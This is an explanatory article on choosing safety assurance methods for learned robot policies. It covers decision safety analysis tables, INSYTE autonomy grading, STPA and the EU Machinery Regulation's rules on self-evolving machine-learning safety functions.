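# Choosing safety assurance methods for learned decision-making in autonomous robots

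## What safety assurance is and what learning changes

Safety assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe. Engineers have done it for decades on aircraft, railways and factory machines, and for most of that time a person either operated the machine or had written the rules it followed. An autonomous robot has no such operator. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2020) defines an autonomous system as one that makes decisions independently of human control, and treats this capability as a spectrum. Some robots also lack written rules, because their developers instead train a model to select the robot's actions. This is called learned decision-making, and the resulting mapping from what the robot perceives to what it does next is called a policy.

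*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) mentions London's Docklands Light Railway, one of a class of driverless systems with good safety records. Physical barriers keep people off such tracks, and signalling controls the traffic. A robot that carries parcels along an office corridor has neither protection. Its developers also cannot fully state its objective. "Get the parcel there without hurting or obstructing anyone" leaves out most of the details, which a human courier would fill in without noticing.

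### Sensing, understanding, deciding, acting

McDermid and colleagues describe an autonomous system as repeating a cycle of four steps: sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. The system senses its surroundings, for example by measuring air pressure with a barometer. It understands them by deriving more abstract properties from the readings, such as altitude from pressure, corrected for the weather. The measured and derived properties together form the world model, the system's internal representation of where it is and what is around it. The system then chooses a course of action and carries it out. The action changes the surroundings, as when picking a raspberry removes it from the plant, so the next cycle starts from a different state.

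In *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*, Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid (2022) describe small robots they were developing to deliver packages in a three-storey university building. When a robot approaches a blind corner, its software identifies the corner from optical sensor readings and a map. The decision step then chooses whether to carry on, slow down, take another route, or stop and wait.

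A learned policy can be used at several places in this cycle. It can plan the route while a conventional controller drives the wheels along it. It can also control motion, turning a conventional planner's path into wheel or joint movements. Developers often train such a policy by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error against a numerical reward. A single model can also cover nearly the whole cycle. A vision-language-action model, for example, is a large neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements, with no separate world model for an engineer to inspect.

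Where the policy sits in the system affects what anyone can prove about it. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, reports on a 2024 seminar of safety and machine learning specialists. The participants knew of successful experiments in formal verification (mathematical proof that a model of the software has a stated property) on decision-making and path-planning components, but thought it unlikely that neural networks could be verified in the same way. They also expected modular designs to be easier to explain than black boxes, which is one argument against a single end-to-end model.

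### Safety, and reasons to believe in it

A hazard is a condition of the whole system that can lead to an accident under certain circumstances, such as a robot moving at full speed towards a corner that hides a person. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Under the European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the European Commission uses that combination to judge how dangerous a category of machine is. Severity can differ even when the probability of harm is the same, since the same slow collision might bruise an adult and break a small child's bones.

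The regulation also defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. The standard example is a protective stop, which halts the robot when a person comes too close. Choosing the quickest route to the lift is not a safety function, even though a bad choice can also hurt someone.

Developers usually use a safety case to present their reasons for confidence that a system is safe. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) adopts the common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. The application and environment matter a good deal for robots because identical hardware can present different hazards in different settings.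 McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that might work in a factory or in a retirement home. The evidence supports the claims at the bottom of the argument and can include test results, analyses, proofs and review records.

Safety and assurance are separate. A robot might run for years without harming anyone even though nobody could justify its deployment, while a robot with extensive safety documentation might injure someone in its first week. Troubitsyna and colleagues add that safety is a property of the system, not of the learned component alone, so a "safety metric" for a trained model is a contradiction in terms. A developer can measure the model's performance, but needs an argument to connect that measurement to the safety of people near the robot.

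Assurance uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about whether that argument is complete and valid. Suppose a parcel robot completes 500 trial deliveries without touching anyone. If the deliveries are independent and resemble the ones to come, the collision rate is below about 0.6% per delivery with 95% confidence. That figure describes risk. Assurance uncertainty concerns whether the trials resembled later service and whether the developers missed a hazard, and another 500 runs along the same corridor would barely reduce it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) expects developers to begin with existing risk management techniques but finds that machine learning brings a level of uncertainty that needs new approaches.

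### Methods that do different jobs

Developers looking for a method will find three kinds of documents, which serve different purposes. A safety standard prescribes which analyses to carry out, what to test and what to record. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing a safety argument as a diagram. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines it as a generic language for documenting arguments in any domain. GSN prescribes no engineering work on the robot, so a flawless diagram could be based on worthless tests. Autonomy-specific guidance covers the additional work and argument that a system needs when no human controls it.

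Developers therefore often don't have to choose between GSN and a standard. In SACE, for example, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues assume that a conventional safety process is already in place and describe their activities as modifications or additions to it. They draw their argument patterns in GSN and rely on a companion document, AMLAS, for trained components. The developers of the parcel robot could follow an established standard for the protective stop, use SACE to identify which decisions are dangerous, and present both sets of results in one GSN argument.

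Combining methods doesn't settle how much evidence is enough. McDermid and colleagues, several of whom helped write SACE, concede that their approach is not precise about the level of evidence a safety case needs. They say that other generic frameworks for autonomy also generally lack objective criteria for compliance. Established software standards do set stricter requirements for higher risks, but they were written for conventional software. Developers therefore still have to decide which assurance work to do on each part of the robot and how far to take it.

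### The 4+1 principles when the software is trained

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets out the principles of classical assurance before considering how they apply to AI. This order is sensible because it shows which step of the classical reasoning fails. The most compact set of principles for software comes from *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, by Hawkins, Habli and Kelly. They looked for what the standards for avionics, cars, railways and general electronic systems have in common, and arrived at four principles plus one that applies across the others ("4+1"). None of the five refers to hand-written rules, so they apply to a trained policy unchanged, but it is hard to show that a developer has met them.

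Developers must first define safety requirements that address the software's contribution to hazards. A useful requirement is about a specific failure, since a general demand for correct software is too vague. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly cite infusion pumps with "key bounce", a fault in which the software read one keystroke as several, so that a rate of 10 millilitres an hour could become 100. Osborne and colleagues required the parcel robot to slow to 0.25 metres per second when approaching a blind corner. They also noted that a bag left against a desk creates a blind corner that is not on any floor plan. Such requirements are harder to write for learned software, because they can only cover failures that someone has thought of, and developers often turn to training when they cannot list the situations in advance.

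Engineers must then preserve the intent of each requirement as they break it down into detail. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and overran the runway, and two of the 70 people aboard died. The requirement to prevent air braking until the aircraft was on the ground was sound, but engineers had translated "on the ground" into more than 12 tons of weight on each main landing gear, or wheels turning faster than 72 knots. The aircraft touched down banked to one side, so only one gear carried weight, and its wheel skimmed the water on the runway without reaching the required speed. Neither condition was met, so the software prevented air braking, as its specification required.

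The translation is harder to inspect with a trained policy. Troubitsyna and colleagues note that people write requirements in terms of meanings, while a neural network recognises objects as collections of pixels, and they call the mapping between the two an open challenge. Suppose the parcel robot's developers penalise speed near corners during training and use the building's map to locate the corners. The policy could earn a perfect score by slowing at every mapped corner and still pass the bag at full speed. This would be the same kind of failure as at Warsaw, except that nobody could find the faulty condition by reading the code.

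The next step is satisfaction, which means verifying that the software meets its requirements. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly give the example of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost when a software error probably shut down its descent engines early. The tests had not put enough stress on the touchdown sensing, and better ones might have exposed the fault. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) explains that conventional methods can find errors such as a division by zero or a mismatched pointer on the computers that train and run a model, but are poorly suited to catching performance limits inside the trained model. If the parcel robot brakes too late on a wet floor because it was trained only on dry ones, every line of code may still be correct. The paper focuses on supervised learning, which means training on labelled examples, but says its principles should apply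 to reinforcement learning with some adaptation. The distinction between coding errors and performance limits seems to hold for both.

Software can also meet all its requirements and still do something dangerous that no requirement covers, so developers must identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software itself. In 2005, a Boeing 777 flying out of Perth had false alerts and dangerous autopilot behaviour. One of its accelerometers had failed about four years earlier, and the software had correctly ignored it. But a restart cleared the record of the fault, and when the backup accelerometer also failed, the software went back to using the broken one. A patient analyst could have found this flaw in the design. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly observe that the standards discuss this type of analysis least, even for ordinary software. A trained policy has less design to analyse, because much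 of its behaviour comes from data and reward rather than engineers' decisions. The parcel robot might learn to follow close behind people because that was the fastest way through a crowded atrium in training, and no design document would mention this habit.

The "+1" principle is that confidence in the software must be proportionate to its contribution to risk. The Boeing 777's primary flight computer is the single source of control in pitch, roll and yaw, so it needed the highest level of assurance, with triple redundancy and mathematical proofs. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, a hard-wired protection system backs up the computerised one, which lowered the confidence required in the computerised system. For a learned policy, it is hard to know how much confidence a given result justifies. A developer might report that the parcel robot chose acceptably in 99.9% of simulated encounters,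 but there is no agreed way to convert that number into a level of assurance. Sizewell suggests that a simpler system could handle part of the risk instead. This worked at Sizewell because the two systems fail in sufficiently independent ways. The argument would be much weaker for a protective stop that relied on the same camera as the policy.

### A correct picture and a wrong decision

Much research on autonomous systems concerns perception, such as detecting pedestrians reliably, but Osborne and colleagues found very little on analysing the safety of decisions. Even a robot with an accurate world model might not behave sensibly.

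A robot can perceive its surroundings correctly and still make an unsafe decision. SACE gives the example of a robot whose planned path is blocked by an object, which its world model correctly registers. If the robot continues at its current speed, it collides with the object. If it slows down but keeps to the path, it still collides, though less severely. Going around the object is safe, and stopping may create an obstruction. The world model is the same, and correct, in all four cases. Similarly, an insulin pump can register a rise in the patient's blood sugar but leave the infusion rate unchanged.

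A robot can also act safely when its understanding of its surroundings is wrong. In the analysis by Osborne and colleagues, a parcel robot that has failed to register a blind corner may happen to take another route. Trials that counted only collisions would not detect this error, just as a perception test would pass a robot that detects an object but still drives into it.

The world model may record that something is in the way, but the robot must still weigh an extra minute's delay against a small chance of contact, or decide whether to stop suddenly when someone is walking close behind. In older systems a person made such judgements, either at the controls or by writing a rule at design time, and safety engineers dealt with them largely through training, procedures and supervision. Osborne and colleagues argue that once the human is gone, the safety of decisions becomes a purely technical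 matter. A learned policy gets these trade-offs from the reward or the training examples, where they may never have been stated explicitly. McDermid and colleagues therefore separate the analysis of world model errors that could lead to hazardous decisions from the analysis of decisions that would be undesirable even if the world model were perfect.

End-to-end models make it harder to separate understanding from deciding. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that the two are sometimes difficult to tell apart even in ordinary designs, and inside a vision-language-action model there may be no boundary between them. Their way of describing a hazardous scenario still works, because it records only what the robot is doing, the real state of the surroundings and the decision, not what the robot's world model contained. The description "The robot is following its path, a child is standing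 in it, and the robot keeps its speed" works for any architecture. But with an end-to-end model, the developers may be unable to tell whether the network failed to detect the child or detected the child and kept going, and the two faults need different fixes.

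## Describing the robot and analysing its learned decisions

Developers cannot choose an assurance method for a robot until they have described it. "An autonomous inspection robot" could mean a machine that follows a fixed list of waypoints while an operator watches, or one that plans its own route unsupervised. Robots are usually described by a single level of autonomy, which *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) criticises as too coarse. A car at Level 3 on the main automotive scale has a human ready to take over, but a ship at Level 3 on one maritime scale does not. A low level can also make a system look low-risk even if its developers wrote down few of its requirements and it works in fast-changing surroundings.

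INSYTE (short for "intelligent systems") grades a system from 0 to 5 on each of eight dimensions, which allows 6^8, or about 1.7 million, profiles. Underspecification is the extent to which the system works without explicit instructions, and adaptiveness is its ability to cope with uncertainty and change. Breadth of function depends on how many types of task it performs, and depth on the number and complexity of the steps in each. Environmental diversity covers the kinds of things around the system and their interactions, while environmental dynamism covers how often, how fast and how much the surroundings change. Independence from intervention depends on how often a person must step in, and independence from oversight on how often a person must check. The framework separates intervention from oversight because a robot that rarely needs help may still need frequent monitoring, for instance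 to satisfy the law.

The paper applies the framework to four versions of SCANNER, a four-wheeled robot that inspects solar farms for dirty or faulty panels, weeds and corrosion. SCANNER 1 visits waypoints in a given order and follows written rules to avoid collisions, while operators monitor it remotely. SCANNER 4 receives only the outline of an area and plans its own route using reinforcement learning. Its operators download the sensor data only after an unsuccessful mission. The table gives the ends of each scale and Porter and colleagues' grades for these two versions.

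| Dimension | Level 0 | Level 5 | SCANNER 1 | SCANNER 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Written rules cover every requirement | Engineers mostly set high-level objectives | 1 | 5 |
| Adaptiveness | Works only without uncertainty or change | Anticipates many foreseen changes, reacts to unforeseen ones and improves over time | 3 | 5 |
| Breadth of function | One type of task | Variants of many types of task | 3 | 4 |
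| Depth of function | One routine step | Many very complex steps | 2 | 4 |
| Environmental diversity | Nothing else is present | No limit on types of things or interactions | 2 | 3 |
| Environmental dynamism | Negligible change | Frequency, speed and size of change are high, or two of them are | 4 | 5 |
| Independence from intervention | Needs continuous intervention | Needs none in any intended setting | 3 | 4 |
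| Independence from oversight | Needs continuous monitoring | People audit it only after accidents and incidents | 1 | 5 |

The two robots do much the same job on similar sites, and their grades differ most on underspecification and oversight. An assessor can read SCANNER 1's collision-avoidance rules, and a remote operator may notice when the robot goes wrong. SCANNER 4 has neither readable rules nor an operator, so its developers need evidence about the policy's own decisions, or a safeguard that doesn't depend on them. Adding an operator might not be enough, as Porter and colleagues warn that even expert users are unlikely to be able to check a system with great depth of function in real time.

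### How far to trust the grades

For learned decision-making, the underspecification scale needs the most care. A system is at Level 1 if written rules typically cover over two thirds of its requirements, and at Level 2 if they typically cover under one third, so a robot with half its requirements in rules has no obvious level. Above Level 2, the grade depends on how the developers trained the system, so the same reinforcement learning algorithm can produce robots with different grades. A system trained by trial and error is at Level 3 if its environment was fully specified or human feedback was frequent, and at Level 4 if the environment was partially specified or feedback was infrequent.

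Porter and colleagues suggest choosing the higher level when two seem to fit, to avoid underestimating the risk. Their own examples show how much judgement the grading requires. SCANNER 2 and SCANNER 3 have the same written justification for their underspecification grades, yet one is graded Level 2 and the other Level 3. SCANNER 1 uses predefined rules to respond to several known kinds of change, which matches the description of Level 2 adaptiveness, but it is graded Level 3.

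Sixteen researchers and practitioners tried the INSYTE framework on AI systems and answered a questionnaire. In the first round, four of seven said applying it took "some effort" or less. The team then clarified the level descriptions, and all nine people in the second round answered in that range, though some still struggled to choose between Levels 2 and 3. Fifteen of the sixteen thought the framework could be useful in their work. These are opinions about usability and usefulness, and the paper doesn't report whether separate teams would give the same robot the same grades. The written reason for each grade is therefore more useful to an assessor than the number.

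INSYTE's dimensions also leave out some things that matter for safety, such as the robot's weight, its speed and how badly it could hurt someone. Its environmental grades cover only surroundings that the system can perceive, so a glass door that the sensors miss might not count towards diversity. A developer should use the profile to find where assurance will be difficult, and then examine individual decisions to find what could go wrong.

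### Listing the decisions

Hawkins and colleagues place this analysis in the second of SACE's eight stages, after developers have defined the operating domain and the scenarios the robot will meet there. The developers take one scenario at a time, fix its start and end, and break it into steps. Some steps are understanding points, where the robot needs information about its surroundings, and the developers write these as yes-or-no questions, such as whether an obstacle is in the planned path. Other steps are decision points, where the robot must make a choice, such as whether to slow down. The developers also mark the steps where the robot interacts with its surroundings, including people who have nothing to do with the task. For a parcel robot, these interactions involve visitors and cleaners as well as the sender and recipient.

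At each decision point, the team lists the options and combines them with two descriptions of the surroundings. One is the real state. The other is the belief state, meaning what the robot's world model contains, which may be wrong. The team then works out what would happen in each combination. SACE applies this to a robot that is following a planned path when an object may be in the way:

| Object really in path? | Object in world model? | Option | Outcome |
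|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Keep path and speed | **Dangerous:** collision |
| Yes | Yes | Keep path, slow down | **Dangerous:** less severe collision |
| Yes | Yes | Go around at a safe distance | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Stop and wait | **Possibly dangerous:** obstruction |
| Yes | No | Keep path and speed | **Dangerous:** collision |
| Yes | No | Keep path, slow down | **Dangerous:** less severe collision |
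| Yes | No | Go around at a safe distance | Not possible |
| Yes | No | Stop and wait | **Possibly dangerous:** obstruction |
| No | No | Keep path and speed | Safe |

Stopping gets a warning even when the world model is correct, because a stationary robot can still be dangerous. For example, a robot waiting in front of a dropped box may block the only way out of a corridor during a fire. The danger depends on where the robot stops and for how long, so the team has to look at the location before it can judge the outcome.

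The published table is an extract and omits the case where the world model contains an object that isn't there. Hawkins and colleagues elsewhere give the example of a self-driving car that stops at a roundabout for a non-existent cyclist, so the car behind could run into it. Osborne and colleagues mark a sudden stop for an imaginary blind corner as potentially unsafe. A team that copied only the nine rows above would miss this type of accident.

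The "not possible" entry also needs checking for a learned policy. SACE assumes that a robot cannot steer around an object missing from its world model. This is true of deliberate avoidance, but a trained policy might swerve for an unrelated reason, perhaps into another person. Osborne and colleagues consider a robot that misses a blind corner but happens to take another route. They call the result safe but note the robot's mistaken understanding, which is better here because it records that the robot was lucky.

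### Turning a row into a hazardous scenario

The team then writes each dangerous result as a hazardous scenario in SACE's format, which gives the robot's activity, its surroundings and its decision. The first row becomes "the robot is following a planned path, a static object is in the path, and the robot maintains its speed and direction."

Hawkins and colleagues leave out the belief state because they regard it as a hypothesised cause of the failure. Without the belief column, the six dangerous or possibly dangerous rows reduce to three scenarios: the robot keeps its speed, slows down without leaving its path, or stops where it blocks the way.

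The belief column becomes useful again when developers look for causes. A better depth camera might fix a failure to register a person, but it wouldn't fix a policy that drives the robot at people it has registered. If the developers had written the faulty belief into the scenario, they could have bought the camera and declared the problem solved. With the belief left out, the scenario stays open until they have dealt with both causes.

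Some verification methods start from the agent's beliefs. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) proposes proving that a software agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. The agent has a finite number of choices, so engineers can check them without modelling the real world. Such a proof could rule out the collisions in the first two rows, but not the one in the fifth, where the world model shows a clear path. The method also needs an agent with explicit beliefs, and many learned policies have no beliefs that an engineer can read.

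The team then estimates how severe each scenario could be, which can require more detail about the surroundings. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a wet floor may weaken the robot's braking, so that a robot trying to slow down hits harder than expected. Finally, someone has to check the list, and SACE suggests an independent review by a qualified person, or further analysis such as simulating the scenarios to look for decisions and outcomes that the team overlooked.

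### The decision safety analysis behind the table

The table comes from a method that Osborne and colleagues call decision safety analysis. The team identifies the relevant features of the environment, lists decisions and options, works through the combinations, writes out the hazardous scenarios, and defines mitigations. The team finds the decisions by drawing an activity diagram, a kind of flowchart, for each task. Osborne and colleagues also considered use cases and sequence diagrams, which are common in software design, but these did not make the decisions explicit.

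To find causes, the team uses HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a structured brainstorming technique in which people consider how each part of a system could deviate from its intended behaviour. The team applies it only to the points in the diagram that could contribute to a dangerous decision. For the university's delivery robots, this produced 32 safety requirements, 29 for the robots and three for the building management system. One of those three requires the building management system to enforce lower robot speeds near permanent blind corners. That system cannot detect a blind corner created by a misplaced bag, so a separate requirement has the robot detect such corners itself, for example by checking whether its depth camera's view is shorter than usual at that spot.

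Osborne and colleagues also ran a full HAZOP on every point in the diagrams. It generated 834 lines of analysis but no additional requirements for the robots, which is good evidence that the shorter method saves work. It's weaker evidence that the list is complete, since the same researchers did both analyses on the same description of the building and could have missed the same hazards twice. They tested the method on one type of robot in a controllable setting and don't claim that it generalises.

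McDermid and colleagues include decision safety analysis in SADA, a broader York method for assuring the safety of decision-making in autonomous systems. SADA derives safety requirements for the robot's decision-making from those for the whole robot, and adds ways to verify them, such as using formal methods to construct controllers that adapt under uncertainty. A companion method, SAUS, covers sensing and understanding. Together, SADA and SAUS link SACE to AMLAS.

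SADA gives developers a workable way to analyse decisions, but it is still immature and has no long record of use. McDermid and colleagues cite one paper for it, the delivery-robot study, and acknowledge that their overall approach has limitations and remains work in progress. An undated web entry, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *3.1.3 Identifying deciding deviations*, lists its practical guidance as "To be determined".

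### Missing decisions and coarse descriptions

The analysis can only cover decision points shown in the diagram. Osborne and colleagues found that their method depended on well-defined use cases and a complete model of the operating domain, because a missing element could hide a critical interaction. Decisions to do nothing, such as the insulin pump's decision to leave its infusion rate unchanged, are especially easy to overlook.

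Engineers are more likely to overlook decisions when a robot's policy is learned. The policy may output a new action many times a second, and nothing in the model marks which of those actions are decisions. The parcel robot that learned to follow close behind people would constantly choose a following distance, even if the engineers' diagram had no decision point for it. SACE recommends checking scenarios against data from robots in operation, which could reveal such behaviour. Before deployment, developers can look for it in simulation, although a simulator without crowds would not show how the robot behaves in a crowd.

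A description of the environment can also be too coarse. If some doors in an office are glass, the description needs to distinguish them from other doors, because lidar, which measures distance with laser light, may not detect them. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, Hawkins and colleagues recommend treating children and adults as separate elements. But each extra distinction makes the analysis larger. If the environment has *k* yes-or-no features, each with a real and a believed value, and the robot has *m* options, the full table has 4^*k* × *m* rows. With four options, one feature gives 16 rows and ten features give about 4.2 million. The team has to decide which distinctions could change the outcome of a decision, and should record why it left out the others.

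Yes-or-no beliefs are a simplification. *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* (2022) explains that an autonomous system often has incomplete or contradictory data, so it considers several versions of the situation possible. A parcel robot's software might assign a 30% probability to a shadow being a person. Adding "uncertain" as a third belief would let the team examine what the robot does when it is unsure, which may be when its behaviour matters most.

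### When the options cannot be listed

The table works well for a robot that chooses between four manoeuvres, but many learned policies output continuous values, such as a wheel speed and a steering angle, and a table cannot list every speed between zero and the maximum. Osborne and colleagues' roundabout example shows this difficulty on a small scale. They list "enter the roundabout" as one option, with "variations in speed" in brackets, although the speed could determine whether a cyclist is hurt.

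One solution is to group actions by their consequences. Suppose a robot moves at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react, and then brakes with constant deceleration *a*. Its stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*). With a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, a robot travelling at 1 metre per second stops in 1 metre. If a wet floor halves the deceleration, it needs 1.5 metres. If a person is standing 1.2 metres ahead, the same speed is therefore acceptable on a dry floor but dangerous on a wet one.

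The developers can now replace "keep speed" and "slow down" with "too fast to stop before the person" and "slow enough to stop". Every possible speed falls into one of these groups, so the table is finite again. The developers can group steering choices similarly, by whether the robot's predicted path keeps a minimum distance from people. The approach depends on a measurable boundary between safe and dangerous behaviour. This boundary is fairly easy to define for a collision with someone standing still, harder when the person may move, and harder again for a vague outcome such as obstructing a corridor.

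Grouping actions in this way describes a single moment, but continuous control can also fail through bad timing. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method developed by Nancy Leveson, covers timing by examining the commands that control a system. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists four situations to consider for each command: the controller doesn't give it, gives it when it causes a hazard, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for the wrong duration. For the parcel robot's brakes, these would include failing to brake for a person, braking suddenly with someone close behind, braking too late, and releasing the brakes while the person is still in the way. SACE's table for an object in the path has no row for braking too late or releasing the brakes too early.

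STPA is already used on robots. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies it with HAZOP to a robot that supports breast screening. Its use on trained policies is newer. *RL-STPA* (2026) notes that the steps of STPA map clearly to engineered components but need reinterpreting for neural control policies. The four situations give a team useful places to look, but somebody still has to find out when the policy behaves in these ways.

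Developers can also avoid the problem by training the policy to choose from a short list of manoeuvres, such as continue, slow down, go around or stop, and leaving a conventional controller to carry out the choice. The decision table then applies directly, although the robot may move less smoothly and have no suitable manoeuvre for an unusual situation. This is a reasonable compromise for a parcel robot, whose job needs little more than those four choices. It would be much less suitable for a vision-language-action model that folds laundry, because such a model is useful largely for movements that nobody has listed. Its developers would have to define limits on the robot's outward behaviour, such as speed, force and distance from people, and analyse what happens when the model violates them.

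## What the law and regulators already require

Developers can start choosing assurance methods once they know which decisions their robot makes and how those decisions could hurt someone, but the law limits some of their choices. In the European Union, it determines whether they may approve the robot themselves or must bring in an outside assessor. For a robot with a learned policy, this depends largely on whether any trained part of the robot performs a safety function.

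### Who has to approve the robot

The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Anyone who builds a machine for their own use counts as its manufacturer, so a university that makes delivery robots for its own corridors has much the same duties as a company that sells them. The regulation's exclusions include machines specially designed for research and used temporarily in laboratories, and household appliances that EU electrical or radio equipment law already covers. The household appliance exclusion may apply to some home robots.

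The essential health and safety requirements in Annex III of the regulation mostly describe results. For example, errors in the logic of a control system must not lead to hazardous situations. This applies to every control system, so it covers a learned route planner as well as a protective stop. Manufacturers can follow harmonised standards, which are European standards whose references the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. A robot that conforms to them is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. The standards are voluntary, and a manufacturer may use another solution if its technical file, which may include a safety case, demonstrates compliance.

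The regulation is stricter about who does the checking. Annex I lists the products that may or must go to a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

| Product | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Machinery outside Annex I, which has no general entry for robots | The manufacturer |
| Annex I, Part B, such as protective devices that detect people | The manufacturer, if it follows harmonised standards or common specifications that cover every relevant requirement; otherwise a notified body |
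| Annex I, Part A, which includes some machine learning systems | Always a notified body |

Part A covers systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". It has one entry for safety components, which suppliers sell separately, and another for machinery with such a system built in. For machinery, the compulsory assessment covers only the built-in system that ensures the safety function. A notified body would therefore have to assess a parcel robot's self-evolving person detector, but the manufacturer could still assess the wheels, the battery and a route planner with no safety function. If the manufacturer bought a detector that a notified body had already assessed, the robot would not need a new third-party assessment just because it contained that detector.

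### Whether a frozen model evolves

Developers often train a policy, fix its parameters and install the same version on every robot. Such a policy doesn't learn in service, so it is unclear whether it has "self-evolving behaviour". The regulation doesn't define the term, and Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, reports considerable debate about it among AI practitioners and legal experts.

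The wording gives some support to excluding frozen models. If every trained model counted, "self-evolving" would add nothing to "using machine learning approaches". Annex III also requires manufacturers to assess hazards from any "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour that is foreseeable when it goes on the market, which makes most sense if the behaviour changes afterwards. Recital 55, in the explanatory text before the articles, says compulsory third-party assessment should not apply to software "incapable of learning or evolving".

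However, the recital adds that such software is "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", which fits poorly with a neural network that engineers trained because they could not write the rules. Recital 54 justifies third-party assessment by pointing to data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. A frozen network depends on its training data and can be just as opaque as one that keeps learning. Article 6 also allows the Commission to put a category that poses a serious risk in Part A if harmonised standards are lacking or existing risk assessment methods leave a degree of uncertainty. Both conditions could easily apply to a frozen network.

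The narrow reading has a slight advantage because it fits the wording of the articles better. The broad reading fits the reasons given in the recitals, which courts can use to interpret the articles but not to override them. The narrow reading's slight advantage is a weak basis for skipping a compulsory assessment. Intertek, a certification company with a commercial interest in the broad reading, says the term covers much more than many technologists would assume.

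The European Commission has not yet settled the question. It is preparing a guide to the regulation, but the guide will be "purely supportive and non-binding", according to the minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) mentions a "wide variety of positions" among the experts drafting the part on AI safety functions and software safety components. The subgroup's leader therefore wrote a base proposal for the others to comment on. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a trade page updated on 11 November 2026, reports that the expert group has approved four chapters. One covers cybersecurity and parts of the rules on control systems, but the drafters have not fully approved the text on AI safety functions.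 IBF Solutions also describes a joint position calling for the AI provisions to be postponed until at least 24 months after the official interpretation is complete.

The dispute matters most for a frozen model that the manufacturer builds into its own robot. The manufacturer could assess a learned protective stop itself under the narrow reading but would need a notified body under the broad one. The supplier of a separately sold person detector might need a notified body under either reading. Even if the detector falls outside Part A, it appears to fall under Part B, which allows self-assessment only if harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement. The European Commission's minutes record concerns that existing standards only partly cover the new requirements, especially for AI and cybersecurity.

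The term also affects robots whose safety functions are entirely conventional. Annex III has special rules for control systems with self-evolving behaviour or logic that are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy, and some of these rules apply even when the system performs no safety function. Such a control system must not make the robot act outside its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the robot at all times. Where software ensures a safety function, the manufacturer must also enable data on its safety-related decisions to be recorded and keep each record for a year. A developer can prepare for the broad reading with fairly little work by defining the movement space, enforcing it outside the policy and keeping the logs. Booking a notified body is a bigger commitment, so it makes sense for developers of a learned safety function to get a written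 legal opinion first.

The risk assessment should cover software updates that the manufacturer foresees. An unplanned change after sale, such as retraining a frozen policy, can count as a "substantial modification" if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and if the machine then needs certain new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change professionally takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine. A warehouse operator that fine-tunes a robot's policy on its own aisles could therefore become responsible for the robot's conformity.

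### What the 2026 amendment changed

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems on matters such as risk management, data quality and documentation. Robot makers were due to apply those requirements alongside the Machinery Regulation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changed this by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Only a few provisions of the AI Act apply directly to high-risk AI in Section B products, including the test for what counts as high-risk. The other requirements have to come from the law for the product itself. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the Machinery Regulation is now the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

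The Commission must still write health and safety requirements for high-risk AI and add them to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, under Article 3 of the amendment. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's main technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. The Parliament or the Council can object to the Commission's text, so the details remain uncertain. Until harmonised standards or common specifications on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can rely on the relevant ones under the AI Act.

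For up to eighteen months, a notified body may have to assess a learned safety function against general machinery requirements, without the detailed AI ones. A manufacturer planning to sell a robot beyond 2028 should probably start keeping records of its training data and test results now, because it may be unable to reconstruct them later.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises the move. It argues that AI increasingly performs functions once left to mechanical safeguards or human judgement, and that workers can die when it fails. But the amendment requires the new rules to give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. Whether workers lose protection will depend mainly on the rules the Commission writes and whether it meets the deadline.

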